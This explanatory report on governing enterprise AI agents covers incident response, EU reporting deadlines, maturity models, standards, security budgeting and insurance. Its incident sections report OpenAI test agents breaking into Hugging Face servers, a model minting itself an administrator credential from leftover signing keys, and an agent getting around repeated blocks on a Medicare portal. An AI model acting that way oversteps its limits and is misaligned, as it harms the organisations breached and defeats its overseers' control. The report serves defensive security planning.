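To work out what had happened, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute, and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). SANS adds that the records contained the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware. Investigators therefore had to separate real damage from failed attempts, monologues and benchmark code.

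Hugging Face used language models for this too and says they did in hours what would usually take days. But the commercial models it tried first, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused much of the work because the material was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A small company probably can't do this during an emergency, but it can ask a security firm beforehand which tools the firm would use.

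The reconstruction is unusually detailed because the agents left logs in a code sandbox. Human intruders are less likely to leave such logs, so other victims will probably have to rely on their own records. Hugging Face could recover 17,600 actions, but the agents may have taken more.

The agents did less damage than their level of access might suggest. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected with the test they were trying to pass.

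### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

A company should decide in advance which alarms stop an agent and who can make that decision. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

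For the invoice system, the response could go in this order:

1. **Halt the agent.** The person on duty switches off automatic payments in the program and disables the bank login, then cancels any queued or scheduled work. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough. It's better to suspend the machine than to delete it, since deleting it would destroy evidence.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Disabling a login may not end sessions that are already open, so the company has to close those too. It should replace every credential the agent could read, beginning with any that can create others. In a separate OpenAI test on 19 July, a model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to make itself a new administrator credential, according to Axios.
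3. **Preserve the records.** Someone copies the logs, the model's inputs, the settings and the version numbers to a place the agent's accounts can't reach, and turns off automatic deletion.
4. **Reverse its actions.** The accounts team works backwards from the latest action, using the bank's and the ledger's records. It also has to check what other people have done since on the basis of a wrong entry. If an intruder controlled a machine, SANS recommends rebuilding it from a known-good copy over trying to retrace an attack path that may be partly fictional.
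5. **Notify.** The company tells the affected suppliers, its insurer and any authority it has to inform.

These steps overlap in practice. If money has already left the organisation, someone should phone the bank while a colleague is still halting the agent. The legal time limits may also start before anyone reaches the fifth step.

The Cloud Security Alliance says that replacing credentials on a large scale, rebuilding systems and using AI to reconstruct the timeline worked at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from one incident which measure mattered most.

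Some actions are impossible to reverse, whatever the company does afterwards:

| Action | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|
| Changing a ledger entry | Yes, but not the payments made on the basis of it |
| Deleting records | Only with a backup that the agent couldn't delete |
| Making a bank transfer | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the recipient moves the money |
| Sending an email or confidential data | No, it can only ask the recipient to delete it |
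| Exposing a password | No, but it can replace the password |
| Accepting a supplier's offer | Perhaps only with the supplier's agreement |

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If the program collects approved payments during the day and sends them at 4 p.m., the company has several hours to stop a wrong one. Suppliers won't mind the few hours' wait. Instant transfers remove this protection because, within the euro area, they must arrive within ten seconds.

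The company should practise all of this, including at a weekend. A drill might reveal that the duty engineer doesn't have permission to disable the bank login, or that nobody in accounts remembers how to pay an invoice by hand. The company should restart the agent only once it understands the cause and has rerun the tests, preferably with lower limits for the first few weeks.

### Reporting deadlines in the EU

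NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive for medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and some manufacturing, such as machinery and vehicles. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, which follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2.

| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
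| Second | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first report |
| Final | Within one month of the second report | Within one month of the second report, or of its latest update |

Suppose a bank becomes aware of an incident at 09:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00. Its first report is due by 19:00 that day and, if it sends that report at 19:00, its second is due by 19:00 on Thursday. If a financial firm classifies an incident as major more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, the first report is due within four hours of the classification. A machinery maker that became aware of a significant incident at 09:00 on Monday would have until 09:00 on Tuesday for its first report and 09:00 on Thursday for its second.

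Many agent failures won't reach these thresholds. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. At a medium-sized manufacturer, one wrong payment of $42,000 probably wouldn't count, but an intruder with control of the whole payment system probably would, even before stealing anything. NIS2 is a directive, so the company also has to check the national law that implements it.

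If personal data leaks, the General Data Protection Regulation separately requires the organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches.

All of these deadlines depend on when the affected organisation becomes aware of the incident, rather than when it happens, so an organisation that does not detect an incident can remain within the rules for months.

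### The Medicare portal and the wait for a vendor's notice

Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites in June. The agent had been looking up medical spending in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes these dates from government emails and text messages and gives them in Australian time.

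| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September, 18:00 | The agency takes the portal offline after confirming the flaw |

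The notice arrived 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded the break-in. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public inbox.

Services Australia was also slow, taking more than five days to close the portal after it received the email. This was partly because nobody read the message for a day and a half, and then it was the weekend. The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

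The timeline includes no alarm at the agency before the email. Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around. Tracking repeated refusals followed by a successful request from the same source might have drawn attention to the agent in June.

On 18 September, 91 days after the break-in, the agency's staff were still going through logs to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing to check, and one that deleted them after 90 would have lost the logs from the day of the break-in while still investigating. Keeping records of tool calls, logins and refused requests for a year seems reasonable, even if the full text has to be deleted sooner.

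Hugging Face had already found the intrusion itself when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. A victim that relied on OpenAI to detect the attack would have learned of it at least a week after it ended.

Both cases involved a laboratory's agents in its own tests, not agents that the victims had deployed, so they provide little evidence of how well a company can monitor its own invoice agent. They provide more evidence about notice from vendors, though two incidents at one company are a small sample. OpenAI deserves some credit for the Medicare notice, since it found the break-in during a review of billions of agent runs and Services Australia might otherwise never have known.

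Vendors' promises may not shorten the wait by much. A ministerial adviser's email, quoted by Information Age, cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but OpenAI presumably decides when an incident is ready. A customer with enough bargaining power should ask for a notification deadline that starts when the vendor first suspects that an incident affects the customer. It should also ask for the right to export its agents' logs from the vendor's servers. Any company can give its vendors a security contact address that someone checks at weekends.

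## A separate programme or an extension of existing security

Keeping a register of agents, limiting their rights, rerunning tests, reading alarms and practising a shutdown take staff time. A company can set up a new programme for this work or give it to the people who already run its security. It can also avoid much of the work by keeping agents away from anything sensitive. Each option has serious advocates, though most of them have a commercial interest.

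### Who should do the work

OWASP wants one programme to cover both accidents and attacks because the same limits on an agent's rights help against both, as Help Net Security reports in its account of the Replit case. Ariel Fogel, who co-led OWASP's report on agents, also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that shared records and incident plans help teams avoid misdiagnosing a failure while it is happening. When the invoice agent pays $42,000 on a $4,200 order, nobody knows at first whether an attacker was involved. A security team that finds no intruder might close the case while the model keeps misreading invoices.

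Fogel also argues that agents act too fast for monitoring designed around people. He works for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. But OWASP argues for joint work with a named owner, which a company could arrange without creating a new department.

Mimecast takes the opposite view. It sells email security and tools for managing insider risk, the risk from people with legitimate access. Its chief marketing officer, Adenike Cosgrove (2026), argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. In SC Media's *Mimecast's Leslie Nielsen on why human risk doesn't stop at people*, the company's CISO likewise calls it a mistake to treat agents as a standalone category.

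This argument works well for agents that use an employee's login. If a sales assistant can open the payroll folder, so can her agent, and removing her access solves both problems. The company already has staff who grant and remove access. Insider-risk teams also deal mostly with people who mean no harm. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* (2026) cites a Ponemon report that attributes 53% of insider events to negligence or error and 20% to compromised or manipulated users. The invoice agent's model is likely to fail in the same two ways, through error or manipulation.

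But the comparison with employees has limits. An agent may obey an instruction hidden in a stranger's invoice, which few accounts clerks would do, and an update can change the behaviour of every copy of an agent overnight. Inherited access is also partly a bad habit that companies should stop. In a Palo Alto Networks survey covered by Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. Mimecast's position also suits its products. According to Help Net Security's *Mimecast introduces AI agent governance and managed threat response* (2026), its new Agent Risk Center applies to agents the risk model that the company already uses for people.

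The third option is to wait. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its analysts worried that sensitive data would reach the vendors' servers, that web pages would mislead agents, and that employees would have the browser complete their compulsory security training. Waiting makes sense while defences are improving quickly, because a company that adopts an agent a year late loses only a year of benefits. But Gartner's advice predates the large fall in prompt injection success rates during 2026, and a ban without an alternative may lead employees to use agents without approval.

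Outright bans are probably less common than delays. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* that most of the 250 security professionals in a survey were slowing their agent projects. Apono, which sells access management, published the survey.

These positions differ little in practice. Under any of them, the manufacturing company would list its agents, give each one only the access it needs, record its actions and refuse the agent that updates suppliers' bank details. The Five Eyes guidance, which recommends starting with low-risk tasks, is consistent with all three. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who gets the budget and how soon a company should allow riskier uses.

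Most companies seem to have chosen to extend their existing security. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of over 300 security professionals in which existing general-purpose tools were the most common way to secure AI and products made specifically for AI security were the least common. The survey also shows a weakness of this approach. The software connecting models to tools, the data passing through agents, and agents' identities were the assets least likely to have dedicated controls, even though the data and identities were among respondents' greatest worries.

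Extending existing security is probably right for most companies, provided someone is clearly responsible for what the existing teams don't cover. A security team can manage the invoice agent's login, but it won't usually notice that the model misreads one invoice in a hundred. The accounts team might, if measuring this is part of its job. In Zeltser's survey, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

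### OWASP's maturity framework

A maturity model describes a series of levels that a company can compare its practices with. OWASP published one in June 2026 in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. It has two scales, one for how well a company governs its agents and one for the kind of agent it uses. Infosecurity Magazine gives the definitions, and the right-hand columns in the tables below apply them to agents like those already discussed.

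| Governance level | Main features | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Unaware and ad hoc | No recognition that agents bring distinct risks, little logging, ordinary IT incident handling | Someone in accounts connected it, and IT found out later |
| 1: Experimentation without guardrails | Pilots with no defined limits on autonomy, occasional attack tests, unclear accountability | It runs as a trial, and nobody has decided which payments it may make |
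| 2: Policy-defined, human in the loop | Formal policies, a named owner, human involvement in high-impact decisions, records of versions and components, periodic monitoring | The head of accounts owns it, a person releases each payment, and someone reviews the logs every month |
| 3: Integrated, continuous oversight | Autonomy that depends on risk, real-time monitoring, stop switches, policies enforced by code | Code enforces the payment limits, and an alarm can halt it at any hour |

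| Type of agent | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, adopted without approval | A salesperson's agent on a personal account |
| AT1 | Assistant that the vendor controls fully | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| AT2 | AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | A customer service agent on a vendor's platform |
| AT3 | Agent that an employee sets up without writing code | A workflow that copies orders into a spreadsheet |
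| AT4 | Agent that writes and runs code | Cursor or Codex CLI |
| AT5 | Agent that the company built, with control over its identity and tools | An invoice agent written in-house |

The company identifies each agent's type and checks whether its governance is good enough for that type. If not, it can either invest in controls designed for agents or restrict the agent's permissions until the existing controls are sufficient. The second option is usually cheaper, and OWASP usefully treats it as a proper response rather than a failure.

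However, the types are a poor measure of danger. Copilot counts as AT1, yet its EchoLeak flaw could have exposed a company's internal files, while an AT5 agent that sorts fault reports can do little harm. Stop switches also appear only at level 3, but even a company at level 1 should be able to turn off its agent, and disabling one login may be enough.

Companies that grade themselves may also be too generous. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, criticises the framework for leaving out who validated the claimed level. A simple remedy is to have someone from another department pick an agent and ask the duty engineer to stop it. If that takes all afternoon, the company isn't at level 3, even if its policy documents say it is.

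The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* competes with OWASP's model and fits the case for extension better, because it describes how an existing security programme can adapt to AI. The SANS Institute (2026) released another model in May and mapped it to OWASP's standards and several others. Any company needs only one maturity model. John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's AI work, concedes that a constant supply of guidance puts a "cognitive tax" on busy teams.

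### What four standards cover

Customers and regulators may want evidence beyond a self-assessment. Four documents come up often, and they do quite different jobs.

| Document | What it requires or recommends | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI: policy, roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular review by management | Pass marks for technical tests, or particular limits on what an agent may do |
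| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary outcomes under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), including an inventory of AI systems and ways to deactivate them | Certification, and detailed controls for agents |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security over an AI system's whole life, including threat assessment, limited permissions, testing, monitoring and safe disposal | Most harmful errors that have no security cause |
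| AIUC-1 | Controls and outside testing for AI agents, covering security, safety, reliability, data, accountability and effects on society | Agents outside the certificate, including a customer's shadow agents |

ISO 42001 is the most useful of these for showing a large customer that the company manages AI in an orderly way. An accredited auditor can certify the company, but the certificate doesn't show that the invoice reader is accurate. Each company chooses its controls based on its own risk assessment, so two certified companies may restrict their agents very differently.

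NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free to use, but companies cannot be certified against it. It was published in January 2023, before most companies had agents, and its advice is general. A company that already follows it has a good structure for managing agent risk but still has to decide how to apply the framework's "manage" function to an agent that can make payments.

The ETSI standard is based on a UK government code of practice and gives separate duties to developers and to the organisations that operate AI systems. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The standard is therefore a good source of questions for a vendor, and most of its requirements fit easily into an existing security programme.

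AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the agent itself. Certification requires technical testing at least every three months, which suits products that change often. The company behind the standard also works on insurance for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the standard's success. Buyers mainly need to know whether the certified version had the same tools and permissions as the one they will use.

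The manufacturing company could follow all of these documents without setting a $5,000 payment limit. A certificate is therefore a poor first purchase for a company that has not yet listed its agents.

### A programme for 50 people and one for 10,000

A firm of 50 people is too small to have a specialist team, while a firm of 10,000 needs more than one person with a spreadsheet to manage its agents. The sketch below covers what each might do in its first year, assuming both use agents with access to some important systems.

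| | Firm of 50 | Firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | A director | The CISO |
| Staff | An operations manager for one day a month, with help from the outside IT provider | A lead, two engineers for identities and limits, two testers and a monitoring analyst, with part-time help from legal and procurement |
| Owners of individual agents | Whoever runs the process | A named manager in each business unit |
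| Months 1–3 | Ask staff what they use, list the agents, remove unnecessary rights and set payment limits at the bank | Compare identity, network and software records, and restrict the most dangerous agents first |
| Months 4–6 | Give each remaining agent its own login, and test it on 100 old cases | Make registration a condition of getting credentials, and build a shared set of tests |
| Months 7–12 | Practise stopping each agent, and check contracts and insurance | Add central logs and alarms, hold a weekend drill, and renegotiate notification terms with vendors |

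The small firm should choose finished products with safe defaults wherever it can, since this leaves the most work to vendors. It shouldn't build its own agents or buy a monitoring platform in the first year. If no one is willing to take responsibility for a payment agent, the firm should have the agent draft payments for a person to send.

The large firm's central team of six shouldn't approve every small change, because requests would soon back up. It could instead publish limits within which business units may set up agents themselves, and review only the agents that exceed those limits. No study shows that six is the right size for the team. A firm with five important agents could manage with fewer people, while a bank that builds hundreds of its own would need more.

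Both firms can use the same few measures:

- the share of agents with a named owner and their own credentials
- how long it takes to stop an agent and replace its credentials in an unannounced drill
- how many planted errors, such as wrong account numbers, the checks and the staff catch
- whether someone can reconstruct one randomly chosen action from the logs within an hour.

Other companies' results give a rough idea of what to expect. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had defined owners, and 58% took five hours or longer to detect and respond. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials. A small firm with one administrator and three agents should be able to do much better.

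The number of unregistered agents found is harder to interpret, because it will rise when the company starts looking for them. A manager who gets a bonus for reducing that number could earn it by looking less.

Large companies, at least, seem to have money for security. Zhang and Colby (2026), in *The New Security Agenda*, surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. For 2027, 87% expected higher security spending and nearly half expected more security staff, though most of the extra money would go on tools. Rodin (2026), who runs a company that sells security for internal agents, notes in *Securing AI Agents Necessitates Autonomous Governance* that the share of these CISOs who ranked such security as a top-five priority rose by 28 percentage points, the largest rise of any priority in the survey.

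ETR (2026) surveyed 517 technology leaders and found that 59% planned to spend more on protecting generative AI, but only 26% planned to raise their total security budget by 10% or more, down from 40% in 2024. At many companies, a new agent programme will therefore have to compete with existing security work for funding. ETR also found that identity security remained the highest-priority category, which again favours extending existing security.

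### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two economists at the University of Maryland, published a model in 2002 of how much a company should spend on preventing a security loss. Suppose a loss of L would happen this year with probability v if the company spent nothing extra. Spending z lowers the probability to S(z, v). The company then wants to minimise

S(z, v) × L + z

which is the remaining expected loss plus the cost of the protection. It should keep spending as long as the next pound reduces the expected loss by more than a pound.

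Take a company with a 10% yearly chance of losing £2 million, so that its expected loss is £200,000. If the first £50,000 of spending halves the probability, and further spending brings smaller gains, one possible formula is

S(z, v) = v / (1 + z / 50,000)

The best amount to spend is then £50,000. This lowers the chance of a loss to 5% and the expected loss to £100,000, for a total cost of £150,000. Spending another £50,000 would lower the expected loss by only about £33,000. If it took £200,000 rather than £50,000 to halve the probability, the company would do best to spend nothing.

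Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas like this one:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β and S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. For both families, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, where e is about 2.718. For this company, that ceiling is roughly 37% of £200,000, or about £74,000. The ceiling holds however effective the protection is, but the best amount reaches it only if each extra pound cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion and the full £74,000 cuts the risk by about 63%. The best amount is lower if protection is weaker, because it is worth less, or stronger, because the company needs less of it. A company that spends the full £74,000 under these conditions still has an expected loss of about £74,000 a year.

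People sometimes treat 37% as a recommended budget, but it is a maximum, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Each extra pound does less good than the one before.
- Spending makes the loss less likely but doesn't change its size.
- The company cares only about its average cost, so a small chance of bankruptcy gets no extra weight.
- There is one kind of loss in one period, and the company knows its probability and size.

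The 37% limit depends on the first assumption. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed a formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but in which the best spending reaches 50%. After relaxing the conditions slightly, he found cases arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken showed the same year that the limit can also fail when returns on protection rise at first and then fall.

This could happen with agents. Suppose an attacker can reach the bank through either of two connectors and will use whichever one is open. Securing only one would not reduce the risk, but securing both for £150,000 would remove the entire expected loss of £200,000. The company should then spend £150,000, or 75% of its expected loss.

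The second assumption also fits agents badly. The manufacturing company's payment limits reduce the cost of each mistake, but they don't stop the agent from being misled. The model would show no benefit from these limits unless the company recalculated L.

The biggest problem for most companies is that nobody knows v. If the true chance of the £2 million loss is 2%, the ceiling falls to about £15,000, and if it is 20%, the ceiling rises to about £147,000. The calculation is still useful for catching plans that are far too large or small. The firm of 50 sketched above might spend 60 hours on setup and then eight hours a month, which at £50 an hour comes to £7,800 in the first year. If the model's assumptions hold, that is too much unless the firm's agents create an expected loss of at least £21,000 a year. A firm whose only agent drafts marketing emails should do much less.

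### Do programmes reduce losses?

There is reasonable evidence that particular controls work, such as tests in which a payment limit works every time, but much weaker evidence that whole programmes reduce losses.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025 is often cited as evidence that access controls help prevent AI breaches. Of the 600 organisations it covered, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. But every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind, so there is no comparison group to show whether access controls made a difference. If 97% of unaffected companies also lacked the controls, the finding would show no benefit. If only half of them did, the odds of an incident would be about 32 times higher without controls than with them. The finding also depends on very few cases, because 13%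 of 600 is 78 organisations, and only two or three of those (3%) had proper controls.

IBM also reported that breaches cost about $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. Companies that don't know which AI tools their staff use are probably worse at security in other ways too, so shadow AI may not have caused the difference. IBM sells security products, but the study would have these problems whoever paid for it.

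OWASP (2026) says the 2026 edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications draws on thousands of real incidents. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that the risk would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

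That's hard to believe of most companies, though it would be good evidence for security programmes if it were true. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of 113 CISOs hadn't tested their AI systems. In ETR's survey, a fifth of organisations had no security controls specific to agents and only 3% had deployed them broadly. Criminals may have easier methods for now, such as stealing passwords. Victims may also fail to recognise an injection or choose not to report it. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and they would struggle to tell an injection from an ordinary mistake.

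OWASP notes that misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or agents rely on, is one of the leading threats by number of incidents. A programme that spent its whole budget on defending against attackers would therefore miss a common source of harm. This is probably the best evidence for OWASP's view that safety and security work belong together.

Most surveys of security leaders measure how worried or well prepared respondents feel. They also tend to report a shortage of what their sponsor sells. In the table, for example, Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026) covers NetFoundry's survey, Netskope issued the Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports the company's own survey.

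| Sponsor | What it sells | What its survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Identity management | Fewer than half of CISOs can confidently say where their agents are and what they may access |
| NetFoundry | Secure connections between machines | Only 15% are very confident that existing tools can protect AI |
| Netskope | Inspection of network traffic as it passes | Only 23% say they enforce AI security at the point of action |
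| Palo Alto Networks | Cloud security | Only 36% can monitor AI behaviour in production |

The findings may all be true, and they agree to some extent, but none of the figures shows that companies with the missing product lose less money. Incident rates also vary between surveys. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 47% of organisations had a security incident involving an agent, while in its earlier survey, which Token Security paid for, the figure was 65%.

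A survey by the consulting firm BCG and the research network GLG comes closer to the right question. Of its 302 respondents, it compared the 18 with seven or more active controls to the 26 with three or fewer. These groups are so small that a single answer moves the first group's result by more than five percentage points. The causation could also be reversed, since a company that has just suffered an attack has a good reason to add controls.

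Insurers have better data in one respect, because they know about customers who made no claim. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Hardening, which means switching off unneeded features and using safe settings, had the strongest association with avoiding incidents. Organisations that did it were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. They may also have been more careful in general, and the data predates the spread of agents. Even so, it suggests that a company should get basic security right before it buys anything new.

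Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who works on trustworthy AI, has said that controlled comparisons do not exist. One reason is that such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of companies without a programme suffer a serious loss each year, and a programme halves this. Researchers would need to follow about 435 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to persuade half the companies to go without a programme.

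A large company could run a smaller experiment on itself. With 200 similar agents, for example, it could introduce a new control for a random half first, then compare how many planted errors and injections get through in each half. This would be better evidence than any of the surveys, though it wouldn't measure money lost to real criminals. For now, the case for a programme rests mainly on how its controls work and on the size of the losses they could prevent.

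### Insurance

A company can insure some of its residual risk, but its existing policies may not cover its agents. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from the data firm Verisk to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its other business policies. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so a company needs to check whether its own policy contains one.

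Insurers worry about many customers claiming at once because most agents depend on models from a few companies. A bad update or widely shared attack could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week. An insurer can't spread that risk across customers as easily as it can the risk of fire.

A general liability policy usually wouldn't cover the invoice agent's payment to a criminal, so the company would have to look at its cyber or crime policy. Cover for fraudulent transfers often has a lower limit than the rest of the policy, and may apply only when a criminal has deceived an employee. If the criminal deceived an agent instead, the insurer might dispute the claim. It might also dispute a claim if the agent paid the wrong amount because it misread a decimal point, since no criminal was involved. The company should ask the insurer about both cases and get the answers in writing.

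An organisation's answers on its insurance application matter too. Suppose the manufacturing company told its insurer that a person releases every payment, and later allowed automatic payments of up to $5,000. If it didn't report the change, the insurer may have grounds to reduce or refuse a claim. Whoever approves new rights for an agent should check the insurance at the same time.
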